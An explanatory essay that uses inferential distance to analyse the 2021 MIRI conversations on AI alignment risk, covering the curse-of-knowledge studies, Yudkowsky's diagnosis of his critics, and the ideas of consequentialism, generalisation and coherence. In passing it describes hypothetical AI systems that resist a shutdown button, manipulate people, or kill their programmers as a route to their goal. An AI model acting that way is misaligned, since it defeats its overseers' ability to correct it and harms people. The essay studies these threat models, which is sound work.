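# Inferential distance as an explanation for stalled disagreements about AI alignment

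## What is inferential distance, and who was disagreeing with whom?

Inferential distance is the number of concepts or steps a listener must acquire before an argument can make sense. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, who used it in the October 2007 essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* to explain why scientists so often fail to get through to lay people. In late 2021 Yudkowsky and some colleagues spent weeks arguing in writing with other researchers about how likely advanced AI is to end in catastrophe. Neither side moved much, and Yudkowsky's side had a similar explanation, that the others lacked certain background concepts.

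The argument was about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Everyone was thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people can. Much of the argument depended on what sort of mind gradient descent produces. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which adjusts a neural network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its error.

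One group, here called the pessimists, thinks alignment will almost certainly fail on the present course. The other, here called the moderates, takes catastrophe seriously but thinks it much less certain. The moderates are moderate only compared with the pessimists, and someone who had never worried about AI would probably find both views alarming.

### The 2007 essay

Inferential distance depends on which two people are talking and what one is explaining to the other. LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, has a reference entry on the idea that gives the example of explaining the evidence for evolution to a physicist who has never heard of it. The physicist already knows what evidence is, expects natural causes in an orderly universe, and accepts Occam's razor (the rule of preferring the simpler explanation), so you only have to explain the biology. With someone who has no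 scientific background, you would first have to explain what counts as evidence and why some kinds count for more than others, so a short conversation is unlikely to be enough.

Yudkowsky thinks people misjudge this so badly because humans evolved in hunter-gatherer bands of at most 200 people, which had no writing and passed everything down by speech and memory. Everybody in a band shared the same background knowledge. Someone who discovered a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis was or why drinking water was a good idea. A speaker was hardly ever more than one step away from the listeners, and never had to introduce two new concepts at once. There were no subjects in which ten years of work could lead someone to conclusions a hundred steps from common knowledge.

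Under those conditions, a listener who hears a claim with no visible support can reasonably conclude that the speaker is lying or stupid. A speaker who says something obvious and gets a blank look can reasonably conclude that the listener is stupid or being difficult on purpose. Yudkowsky thinks people still judge each other this way, and that two biases make the problem worse. One is the illusion of transparency, in which you think your meaning is plainer to others than it is. The other is self-anchoring, in which you model other minds as slightly altered copies of your own. So the explainer goes back only one step in the argument when two or more are needed, and the listener expects one step to be enough.

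The essay's main example is a biologist defending evolution as "the simplest explanation". This carries weight with a physicist, because physicists learn a history of science, from Newton to Einstein, in which the simpler theory kept winning. Most other people find it only mildly interesting, because simplicity has never helped them much with office politics or fixing a car. Each side then mistakes the lack of shared background for a fault in the other's character. The listeners decide that the biologist is in love with a pet theory, and the biologist decides that nonscientists are idiots.

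Yudkowsky makes the explainer responsible for closing the gap. A clear argument has to start from what the audience already knows or accepts and build from there: "If you don't recurse far enough, you're just talking to yourself." A speaker loses credibility by making statements that the earlier steps don't support, or by leaning on an argument harder than the audience thinks it deserves at that moment. Yudkowsky also warns speakers not to hint that they are working a dozen steps beyond the audience or have special background knowledge, because the audience will find them condescending. Under this advice, a speaker who really is a dozen steps ahead would be unwise to tell listeners the real reason they aren't following.

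Readers can also apply the idea when they are the listeners, and suspect inferential distance before a mistake if an expert's argument seems to have gaps. This is decent advice for someone new to thermodynamics, but much less clearly good advice for two researchers in the same young field, where the gaps may be real. The biologist in the essay is right about evolution, and Yudkowsky doesn't discuss an expert who is many steps away from the audience and wrong.

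Yudkowsky's evidence is the evolutionary story and his own observation of explanations that failed. The story is a conjecture, but the practical claim doesn't depend on it, because researchers can test directly whether people overestimate how much of their meaning others understand.

### The curse of knowledge

Researchers have tested a closely related effect, the curse of knowledge, in which people who know something tend to overestimate how much of it others know. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named it in 1989. The best-known demonstration comes from Elizabeth Newton's Stanford dissertation, *The rocky road from actions to intentions* (1990), and Chip Heath and Dan Heath retell it in *The Curse of Knowledge* (2006).

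Newton split her subjects into tappers and listeners. Each tapper picked a well-known song, such as "Happy Birthday", and tapped its rhythm on a table, and the listener tried to name the song. Before the listener guessed, Newton asked the tapper how likely a correct guess was. Tappers said 50%, but listeners named only three of 120 songs, or 2.5%. Heath and Heath explain that tappers could not help hearing the tune along with the taps, while listeners heard something like bizarre Morse code.

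The experiment supports the claim in Yudkowsky's essay that explainers overrate their own clarity, but it gives much less support to claims about long chains of concepts. The listeners already knew "Happy Birthday" and lacked only the name of the song being tapped, which the tapper could have told them in two words. Nobody had to learn a new idea, let alone ten that each depended on the one before. Long chains ought to be harder to explain. If a listener grasps each step with probability 0.9, and the steps are independent, the chance of grasping all ten is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. But those numbers are invented for illustration, and Newton's data can't provide real ones.

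Another difference matters more for a dispute between researchers. Newton could look up which song the tapper had chosen, so a listener's wrong guess was a failure of communication, not a mistake by the tapper. In 2021, nobody could look up how difficult it would be to align AGI.

*The curse of knowledge when predicting others' knowledge* (2023) found that people who studied a set of facts became worse at estimating what novices would know. They relied less on their own experience as they studied, and when the experimenters reduced that reliance further, the estimates got no better. The problem seems to have been a lack of good cues about what other people knew, rather than too much reliance on their own knowledge. If this also holds for harder material (the study used single facts, so it may not), an explainer gains little by trying to imagine ignorance and should find out what the listener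 thinks instead. Warning people about the bias or paying them to be accurate doesn't cure it, so having written a famous essay on the subject presumably doesn't offer much protection either.

At least one version of the effect has replicated poorly. In 2007 Susan Birch and Paul Bloom told Yale students a story in which a girl called Vicki leaves her violin in a blue container and her sister moves it while she is away. The students then judged where Vicki would look first. Those who knew where the violin had gone tended to overestimate the chance that she would look there, at least when it was a plausible place for her to look. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated the test in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning* (2014), with seven experiments and large samples. The effect did not reproduce reliably, and they estimated its true size at less than half the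 original figure.

There is very little evidence on disagreements between informed people who have argued for years. *Political polarization* (2023) lists settings in which researchers have studied the curse of knowledge, including markets, courtrooms, medicine and business, and notes that nobody had yet studied it in politics. Politics would be the closer comparison, because each side there thinks it knows something the other doesn't.

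### The two sides

The pessimists are based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name. Nate Soares was running it in 2021. That autumn, according to MIRI's own summary, the situation looked "incredibly grim" to Yudkowsky. He thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment, and he had no promising idea for changing that. He said, with some hyperbole, that success would need a miracle, meaning a development that his model of the world did not predict.

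MIRI's position draws on the Sequences, a large body of essays that Yudkowsky published between 2006 and 2009, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong. *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* is one of them. The essays cover probability, evolution, quantum mechanics, the philosophy of mind and much else, and some of the ideas that came up again in 2021, such as consequentialism and coherence, have roots there. They later became a book, *Rationality: A–Z*. MIRI put this book, which runs to well over a thousand pages, first in the background reading for the 2021 conversations.

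The moderates did not share an institution or a doctrine. The sequence page for the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists their affiliations when the logs came out. Richard Ngo was at the AI company OpenAI, Rohin Shah was at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Paul Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Ajeya Cotra, who had written a report forecasting when transformative AI might arrive, was at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Carl Shulman was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

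None of them thought the problem was trivial. Ngo opened the first conversation by agreeing that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs seems very difficult. He was more hopeful because he expected AIs to be doing most of the work at some point, and he said he was uncertain, over a broad range, how difficult the problem would be. The 2007 essay describes an audience of lay people and scientists from other disciplines, but the people disagreeing in 2021 worked on AI risk for a living, so explaining their disagreement by inferential distance stretches the idea to cover colleagues.

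### The 2021 conversations

MIRI hosted the conversations in private channels on Discord, a chat service. In the first session, on 5 September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky were the main speakers and Soares moderated. Ngo and Soares also kept running summaries in Google Docs, where others could reply. Christiano debated Yudkowsky from mid-September, mostly about whether AI's impact will grow gradually or arrive in a jump. Cotra and Shulman joined later that month, and Shah joined in November. Other participants included Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the AI researcher Beth Barnes, Rob Bensinger of MIRI, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk.

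The collection also includes some material besides chat. Yudkowsky contributed a fictional dialogue attacking Cotra's forecasting method, and Karnofsky answered it in a December essay. The last log, between Shah and Yudkowsky, includes emails and follow-up comments.

Bensinger edited the logs and posted them in *2021 MIRI Conversations*, starting in November 2021. According to MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022), the last ones came out at the end of that month. MIRI fixed typos and a handful of confusing sentences, added paragraph breaks, links and figures, and moved some messages to put replies next to what they answered. It cut nothing of substance except the names of people who preferred not to be named. On 2 March 2022, Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano, Ngo and Shah took questions from the public on LessWrong, in a session announced in *AI views and disagreements AMA* (2022).

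Scholarly disputes usually reach outsiders as finished essays, in which each author has had time to choose which objections to answer. In these logs, readers can see who asked each question and when, if ever, it was answered. That makes the logs unusually good material for judging whether one party failed to understand the other, though they are also messy. In a note added on 6 November, Yudkowsky admitted that he had arrived with theories about what the main sticking point might be and things to say about it, while Ngo had arrived with questions. When he reread the log, Yudkowsky noticed that this made him look evasive, though he thought most of the questions were answered later.

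In the same note, Yudkowsky asked people summarising the debate not to present any single idea as his main one, because what he argues depends on where the other person is stuck. In earlier years, he wrote, people got stuck on whether superintelligence was possible, on the orthogonality thesis (that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal) or on instrumental convergence (that very different goals give a system reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and its own survival). By 2021, people in the circle around Open Philanthropy were mostly stuck on other points.

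Ngo said hello at eleven o'clock. By 11:04, Yudkowsky had offered a general theory of the disagreement, writing that people who think alignment shouldn't be that hard are often missing one of the foundational difficulties.

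## What did the pessimists say the moderates were missing?

Yudkowsky's opening theory was that his opponent would have a procedure for aligning an AGI and wouldn't have noticed that one of its steps was hard or impossible. He said he might look for that step. The theory didn't fit Ngo, who replied that he wasn't confident in any particular procedure. Yudkowsky still thought Ngo was missing something, and over three sessions, on 5, 8 and 14 September 2021, he tried several descriptions of what it was.

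Nobody set the diagnosis out as one argument. If you collect the remarks from the logs and put them in order, you get five premises:

1. Certain concepts bear decisively on how hard alignment is.
2. The moderates lack these concepts.
3. People who lack them will be too optimistic.
4. Conversation cannot convey them.
5. The moderates should therefore become more pessimistic now, before they understand why.

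A moderate can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, a moderate could agree that the concepts exist and that Ngo lacks them, but still think a better explainer could convey them.

### A predictable bias

The first three premises appear together in one message of 5 September. Ngo and Yudkowsky were discussing an AI trained only to prove theorems, which Ngo thought could become far better at this than any human without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that there was "a predictable bias in your estimates", because Ngo didn't know about "the Deep Stuff that is required to prove theorems". Yudkowsky said that humans do mathematics by reusing the reasoning they once applied to chipping handaxes and dealing with other humans, and that someone who knew how this works would find it more plausible that a theorem-prover could also learn to manipulate people.

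His usual comparison is with cars. A system trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, whether you want it to or not. He thinks people who ask for an AI that does one thing and not another are often asking for the equivalent of a system that can drive only red cars, because they can't see what the two tasks have in common.

Half an hour later, Ngo pointed out that people who don't understand minds can see too few separate parts in them as well as too many. If they don't know the mechanisms behind different human abilities, they may lump the abilities together as one thing. Yudkowsky agreed. He said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the separate brain areas that serve them, would be much too ready to assume that any sentient being must both see and hear. He still thought Ngo saw too many parts, but to show that, he would have had to explain what the abilities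 share.

Ngo suggested examining what doing science and taking over the world have in common. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't had much luck explaining this before. He said he could barely explain quantum mechanics to some people, and that was one of the shallow topics.

Yudkowsky said that even if you don't know the specifics, you can realise that the bias should exist in principle, and correct for it. This follows a respectable rule that your probability for a claim today should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold after learning more. If you are certain that a course of study will bring you to 90%, you should be at 90% before you enrol. If you give even odds that it will bring you to 90% or to 30%, you should be at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. But the rule gives people a reason to move towards Yudkowsky's view only if they already expect further study to lead them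 there, which the moderates more or less doubted.

Yudkowsky didn't think this approach worked on people either. On 14 September he said that when he can see how some homework would change his mind, he changes it at once and skips the homework. He found this ability "dramatically missing from many non-Eliezers".

### Homework

On the first day, Ngo offered to explore Yudkowsky's intuitions about how cognition works, but Yudkowsky declined. He said that getting another person to absorb them takes a long discussion, at least given his current ability to explain things. He added that it might even take exercises to help the person see one structure turning up in many places, and that he had "not figured out the homework exercises."

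On 8 September Yudkowsky returned to the problem with two comparisons. In one, his opponents are inventors of a perpetual motion machine. You convince them that their first design is wrong, and they make another. Eventually the design is so complicated that they can't follow the refutation, so you can no longer convince them. He said this had been going on for a very long time.

A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without finding the faulty part, because the laws of thermodynamics rule out every design. Nobody has a comparably well-established law of minds, and Yudkowsky didn't claim to have one. On 14 September he said that if this were a matter of thermodynamics, "we wouldn't even be having this debate". The comparison also overstates his view of alignment, since he had told Ngo on the first day that his model of intelligence rules out very little. He thought people could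 build almost any kind of mind they liked if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but he doubted that anyone would work out the methods in time. If alignment is possible, then proposing a better design after each objection is normal engineering practice.

The other comparison comes from the physicist Richard Feynman's story about teaching in Brazil. His students had learned that "a medium with an index" polarises the light it reflects, where the index is the refractive index, a measure of how strongly a material bends light. Feynman told them to look at water, because although they knew the definition and the rule, they hadn't realised that water is a medium with an index and so polarises the sunlight it reflects.

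Yudkowsky thought he saw the same thing happen later that day. Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be "non-consequentialist" about which plans it outputs, meaning that it wouldn't select them because of the outcomes they lead to. Yudkowsky called this another "look at the water" moment. In his view, a plan just is a path to some outcome, so Ngo was asking for a contradiction. He admitted he felt helpless about how to rephrase the point, or which exercises would make someone see it.

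Yudkowsky thinks people acquire this kind of sight the way children learn arithmetic. Some children see that 1 + 2 = 2 + 1 and grasp that the order never matters, while others need to see it with apples and then again with money. He remembers being young enough to add 3 to 5 by counting "5, 6, 7", and to think there might be some clever way to really get 7. He grasped his own notion of optimisation only at the third example. The first two were human intelligence and natural selection, and the third was an unpublished time-travel story he wrote in 2002 and 2003, in which a paradox steers events so that they come out consistent.

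One exercise he named is to try to design an agent that lets you press its shutdown button without also trying to make you press it, and to watch each attempt fail. He said the trouble is that people have to do this within the framework of expected utility, in which an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. They then announce that they will build an agent that doesn't use expected utility. On 14 September he suggested taking an agent whose choices supposedly can't fit expected utility, working out a series of trades that drains its money, and doing this a few dozen times. He wasn't sure that this was the right homework, and he reported no case of anyone learning the concept from it.

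By Yudkowsky's own account, his essays had also failed to teach many readers to see the principles he was describing, and left them with "a vague spirit of how to reason and argue". This weakens the case for telling the moderates to reread his Sequences. But the record supports only a weak form of the fourth premise, that Yudkowsky had repeatedly failed to convey the concepts and didn't know how to do better. He was still trying, and had been working with Cotra on a separate attempt to explain them, which had taught him how much there was to explain.

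### The typical effective altruist

By the third session, the complaint had widened to people in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and that funds and employs many of the people who work on AI risk. After arguing with Ngo for an hour and a quarter about self-improving AI, consequentialism and utility, Yudkowsky typed what he called "a reiteration of old despair". The "typical Other within EA", he wrote, "has no experience with discovering unexpected order". He said such a person had never found a simple structure that covers many cases, extended it correctly to a case where it didn't obviously apply, and had this be technically useful.

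He thought they had met the sort of person who blames capitalism for everything wrong with the world. That generalisation can also be stretched to cover any number of cases, but it doesn't help you predict any of them. If you know only generalisations like this, you will think Yudkowsky is making another one when he sees consequentialism in a cat catching a mouse.

Yudkowsky offered no evidence about anybody's experience, and at least one of the moderates doesn't fit his description well. In a strategy conversation published by MIRI (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, mentioned that Christiano was developing some "probabilistic metamathematics" that had come out of a November 2012 MIRI workshop. Christiano must therefore have had some experience of technical abstraction. Yudkowsky did say "typical", so one exception doesn't refute him, but Christiano was one of the main people he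 was arguing with.

### Information, practice or talent

In the logs, Yudkowsky suggests that moderates might be missing information, practice or talent. He mixes these three explanations, sometimes within a single message, but the difference matters because each would call for a different remedy.

The simplest possibility is that Ngo doesn't know some fact about how humans prove theorems, and would change his estimate if someone told him. This is closest to the 2007 essay on inferential distance, though Ngo was a colleague and not a lay listener. Yudkowsky knowingly went against the essay's advice not to hint that you have special background knowledge. He told Ngo and Soares that naming the problem out loud sometimes helps to solve it, a lot for him and somewhat less for other people.

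The 2007 essay doesn't cover lack of practice, which is a different problem. Feynman's students already had every step of the argument, and another hour of careful explanation would have given them more sentences to recite. If the moderates are like these students, counting the steps between speaker and listener is the wrong way to measure the gap, and much of the work shifts from the explainer to the listener, who has to do the exercises. This is reasonable to ask in physics, because a student who doubts the answer can check it by looking at the water through a polarising filter. Yudkowsky had no comparable test to offer, so someone who worked through his problems and still disagreed with him could not easily find out which of them had gone wrong.

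On 8 September Yudkowsky also cited talent. He said that he happened to have "extra math talent" for seeing this sort of structure, and that people without it would need many more exercises than he had. He compared this to the advantage that Marcello Herreshoff, a mathematician who has worked with MIRI, has over him in formally proving theorems. He called his own advantage unfortunate because it left him with no sense of which exercises other people needed. The 2007 essay, by contrast, doesn't attribute anything to the listener's lack of talent, and it treats the biologist's low opinion of nonscientists as a mistake.

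In September 2021, Yudkowsky thought talent only affected how much practice a person would need, but by June 2022 he was asking for more. He posted a list of 43 "lethalities", mostly reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Near the end, he wrote that reading the list could not make someone a core alignment researcher. They had to be able to write it from scratch, unprompted. Apparently nobody else had done so, which he took as a sign that humanity still had only one person who could. He didn't understand how the ability worked or know how to train others in it. He allowed that someone might have had all the knowledge but been unable to write it up, though he wasn't hopeful, and he said that some of his own analysis was bound to be mistaken.

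This no longer explains why people disagree, because someone who understood and agreed with every item would fail too. It is also a poor test of ability, because a researcher who thinks half the items are wrong has no reason to write them down, however talented he is. Christiano disputed the inference later that month.

### The argument with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky had explained an opponent's resistance in this way before. In 2008 he debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about whether AI would improve suddenly once it could improve itself. MIRI later published the debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson expected that developers would have to train AI separately for many domains. Yudkowsky argued that abilities generalise, since humans design cars without a "Car Design Cortex".

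On 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as evidence that he could see connections others missed. GPT-3 could do many different things with a simpler design than even he had expected. He said reality had turned out to be further from Hanson's view than his own was. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 favoured Yudkowsky over Hanson, but thought it also counted somewhat against Yudkowsky's present view, because it could do a good deal of reasoning without seeming to pursue goals.

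Ngo said that Yudkowsky's claims about self-improvement and consequentialism both "defer too much to one very high-level abstraction". Yudkowsky replied on 8 September that this might be "what it could potentially feel like from the inside to not get an abstraction". He again gave Hanson as an example, saying that Hanson had kept asking why Yudkowsky trusted his abstractions so much, while Hanson himself trusted worse ones.

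The reply doesn't settle anything, because a person who had correctly noticed someone relying too heavily on an abstraction would feel exactly the same. It also changes the diagnosis, since someone who trusts worse abstractions has a rival theory. The pessimists would then have to show that their own theory is better, and supplying a missing concept wouldn't be enough.

Yudkowsky doesn't consider the 2008 debate an unqualified victory for himself, either. He hadn't foreseen that AI systems would become much more capable without improving themselves. On 14 September he explained that he had concentrated on the most powerful argument against Hanson's objections and missed a more boring way they could fail. He said he had let himself be influenced by an audience that agreed with Hanson, when he should have asked how reality might differ from his own beliefs in either direction. He added that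 if he was wrong about other things, he could plausibly be wrong in similar ways.

### Different listeners and milder versions

That admission is in tension with how Yudkowsky argues. As his note of 6 November said, he talks about whichever point has stopped the other person. He had already complained on 10 September when Ngo's summary called consequentialism the core concept that people have trouble grasping. Yudkowsky corrected this to *a* concept that *some* people have had trouble grasping, and added that there seemed to be an endless list of them. He said he hadn't talked much about consequentialism until people started arguing with him about it, and that he would have been explaining different things if effective altruism had been run by Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses this kind of risk.

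So he thought consequentialism was only the concept that people around EA had got stuck on. The caveat makes the diagnosis a more accurate account of what he believed, but also less definite, because a moderate who masters one concept may still be missing others on the list.

His colleagues were more cautious. In the strategy conversation that MIRI published, Muehlhauser had noted that Yudkowsky's probabilities were more concentrated on certain developments than his own, "because he's thought about it longer than I have or because of something else".

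A short summary in the comments under the third session, probably by Bensinger, explains the disagreement differently. Its author calls it comically oversimplified and says that neither debater endorsed it. According to the summary, Yudkowsky thinks that Ngo, like a lot of people in EA, is too sceptical of useful abstractions and too fond of "modest epistemology", roughly the view that you should put little trust in your own reasoning when other people disagree. On this account the two differ over standards of evidence, so Ngo could learn every concept on Yudkowsky's list and still want to see some successful predictions first. Soares had similarly said during the session that the two might disagree about what conclusions you can draw from what observations.

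In notes of 12 September, Soares gave his fullest account of what Ngo might be missing. He wasn't convinced that Ngo had understood a few points about consequentialism, though he said he might be wrong about that, and about whether Yudkowsky had been trying to make those points. He restated them at length and asked Ngo to paraphrase them, so that everyone could check whether Ngo had understood the argument, even if he didn't accept it. Soares had also noticed that Yudkowsky hadn't quite answered some of Ngo's objections directly.

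Soares suspected that Ngo understood the argument, and perhaps accepted it, but disagreed at the next step. Yudkowsky and Soares think that only an AI capable of powerful, coherent planning could save the world, while Soares guessed that Ngo hoped something much weaker would be enough.

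## What are the missing concepts, and how far can they be explained?

Readers who lack the concepts themselves will find it hard to judge whether Ngo lacked them. Five ideas kept coming up in the September sessions, and the only mathematics they need is addition and multiplication. By Yudkowsky's standard, someone who can only repeat the definitions is no better off than Feynman's Brazilian students. So it helps to apply each idea to an example, and then to a trained neural network, which is where people start to disagree.

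### Consequentialism

Yudkowsky calls a mind consequentialist if it selects its outputs because of the outcomes they lead to. This is separate from the ethical theory of the same name. In the first session of Ngo and Yudkowsky, he avoided the word because he thought it had confused people, and described a search instead. A system has many possible outputs, such as chess moves or limb movements. Each output leads to a result in the world, and some rule scores each result. The system finds outputs whose results score high. If you plan a journey, the outputs are routes, the results are arrival times, and earlier arrivals score higher.

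You can often recognise such a system without looking inside it. A person can find food in a forest or a city, using completely different movements in each, so something inside them must be adjusting the movements to get the food. In a later chat, Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a widely read blog, discussed applying the same test to a blender. An ordinary blender may be very good at blending apples, but Yudkowsky sees no goal in that. He would reconsider if a blender spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, broke into wherever you keep the apples and blended those, especially if it did this in several different houses.

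A cat catching a mouse is a harder case. Ngo suggested that most of the consequentialism must sit between the part of the brain that sees the mouse and the part that moves the legs. Yudkowsky thought this was a risky way to look for it, because you could inspect every neuron, find no search in any of them, and wrongly conclude that the cat wasn't after the mouse. When a cat misses a mouse, small parts of its brain change, and next time the cat uses the changed parts, perhaps without searching through any options. The parts work together to catch mice because earlier hits and misses shaped them, and evolution shaped the way cats learn.

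Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes the outcome pump, a device that has no mind at all. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If you choose heads and flip a coin, you will see heads. You can also set the pump to make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. With a 99% chance of a reset after heads and a 1% chance after tails, the odds shift from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

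In the story, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you are outside in a wheelchair. You set the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. The pump also has a regret button, and makes any future in which you press it extremely unlikely. You reach for the button, but a falling beam kills you before you can press it.

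Yudkowsky wrote the story to show that a simple wish leaves out much of what people value. In 2021 he used the same machine to make a different point. He used to tell people to imagine a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that cares only about the number of paperclips, as a broken time machine that outputs whatever will lead to more paperclips. Some of those outputs would kill the programmers. It is a fact about the world that they would also lead to more paperclips, and any strong enough search will find that fact, however the search works inside. Ngo immediately recognised the idea from the 2007 essay.

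This is hard to apply to a neural network, because the pump has unlimited power to search and the network doesn't. Gradient descent adjusts a network to do well in the situations that come up in training, and the result may be a very large collection of responses suited to those situations. Such a network would be more like a good blender, with nothing inside that could find a new route when the usual one is blocked. Yudkowsky accepts this for some systems. He told Alexander that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, was as far as he knew far less consequentialist than a human. He thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was more consequentialist about Go than people usually are about anything, because it relies so heavily on searching through possible moves, but he limited that claim to Go.

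He replies that the cat is a collection of learned responses too. Difficult problems contain many smaller ones, and he thinks training will usually produce a set of patterns that works for all of them before it produces a separate solution for each. This is a good reason to expect more consequentialism as tasks get harder, but we can't tell from it how hard they have to be.

### Red cars and blue cars

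Yudkowsky's comparison with cars is about what a system could do, which may be much more than it has done. A program that learned on red cars may never have driven a blue one, but it could if it had to. You can try to make the program refuse, but just leaving blue cars out of its training won't make it unable to drive them. Yudkowsky thinks the first good driver of red cars that gradient descent finds will probably be able to drive blue ones too, although he doesn't rule out a program that can drive only red cars.

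The two tasks he has in mind look much less alike than two colours of paint: designing nanosystems (machines built at the scale of molecules) and understanding and manipulating people. He connected them by pointing out that a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world, work out what caused an observation, and usually plan experiments. Planning an experiment means searching for a set-up whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis is true. You can do all of this with people as the subject instead of molecules.

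He also extended his handaxe argument to nuclear power. Nobody's ancestors had more children because they could build a reactor, but he thought the genes that helped them make handaxes and outwit each other were enough to let humans build one.

Narrow systems that beat humans are an obvious problem for this argument. Chess programs don't go on to manipulate anyone, and neither does AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2008 Yudkowsky said that superintelligences would be able to solve protein folding, which some people doubted. He says he couldn't have predicted that a system with much less general intelligence than a human would do it by 2021.

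Ngo suggested that the way an AI is trained could usefully limit it. If you train an AI on experiments that last a few hours or days, it may lose track of what it is doing when you run it for a month, because nothing in its training rewarded a longer memory. Yudkowsky replied that, as he remembered it, the language model Transformer-XL was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo didn't find a factor of ten surprising. He said a factor of 100 would surprise him a little, though he assumed it would happen eventually.

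So they both expected abilities to spread beyond the training tasks, but disagreed about how far. The comparison with cars can't settle this, because everyone knows that a car's colour makes no difference to driving it, while nobody in 2021 had comparable knowledge about nanosystems and people. Yudkowsky allowed that a system might learn enough to design nanosystems without learning to see the larger picture with humans in it. He counted this among the more plausible miracles that anyone could name in advance.

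### Coherence

Suppose you trade five apples for something, trade that for two oranges, and then trade the oranges for four apples. You now have one apple fewer than you started with. If you began with 20 apples and did this five times, you would have 15.

None of these trades looks foolish by itself, but no consistent set of values makes all three fair. If you were happy with each trade, then the thing was worth at least five apples to you, two oranges were worth at least as much as the thing, and four apples were worth at least as much as two oranges. So four apples were worth at least as much as five, which can't be right if you like apples. Your choices are coherent when no series of trades you'd happily make can leave you with less than you started with.

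Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) explains utility with the example of Robert, who runs a hospital and cares only about how many lives he saves. He can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he buys the liver and turns down ten such machines, he saves one life when he could have saved 30. To avoid this waste, Robert has to spend as if he had put one consistent price on a life. He may never think of a number, and might be horrified if you asked him for one. Utility generalizes this price to a unit that can cover everything the agent cares about. The unit is arbitrary, so doubling every utility leaves the agent's choices the same.

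Uncertainty brings in expected utility, the sum of the utilities weighted by their probabilities:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose an apple is worth 1 to you, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to trade your apple for a coin flip that gets you an orange on heads or three plums on tails. The offer is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than the apple is worth, so you should accept.

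John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem about this in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. You can represent the agent as maximising expected utility if, and only if, its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
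- **Transitivity:** if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does after you mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

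The theorem includes nothing about losing apples. People who want to show that an agent has to meet the conditions use separate arguments, called money pumps, in which an agent that breaks a condition accepts trades that leave it worse off. *Coherence theorems*, on Arbital (a site for explaining technical subjects, which Yudkowsky wrote for), gives the broad claim that people usually draw from all this. If an agent's behaviour doesn't fit any consistent ranking of outcomes, the agent must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would do better by the agent's own standards.

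### Do the theorems apply to real agents?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the broad claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk following a dominated strategy. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examines the theorems cited for this claim and finds that none of them states it. His criticism focuses mainly on the completeness axiom.

You might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. It probably wouldn't, so you have a gap in your preferences, and completeness rules out such gaps.

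In a money pump for completeness, you might start with the egg and swap it for the album, since you don't prefer the egg. Then someone offers you the egg back for a dollar. You don't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so you might accept and end up with the egg you started with and a dollar less. Thornley's rule for avoiding this is never to choose something worse than an option you have already turned down. You could have kept the egg for free, so you keep the album instead of buying the egg back. He shows that the rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. It also never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as those are transitive and the agent can foresee the trades on offer.

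Several readers disagreed in the comments. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the title was plainly wrong because the theorems exist and are relevant to coherence. He also asked for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Another commenter suggested that a system's preferences might be incomplete because ranking everything would take too much computation, because it copies the gaps in human values, or because its training makes it do nothing in unfamiliar situations.

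Charlie Steiner pointed out that an agent following Thornley's rule may look from the outside as if it had complete preferences. Once it has swapped the egg for the album, it behaves consistently with that choice. Some commenters added that decision theory is only about outward behaviour. Thornley replied that you can't predict behaviour without first saying what the agent's preferences are about. Suppose an agent pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and will probably stop, but if it cares about the sequence of swaps, it is getting what it wants.

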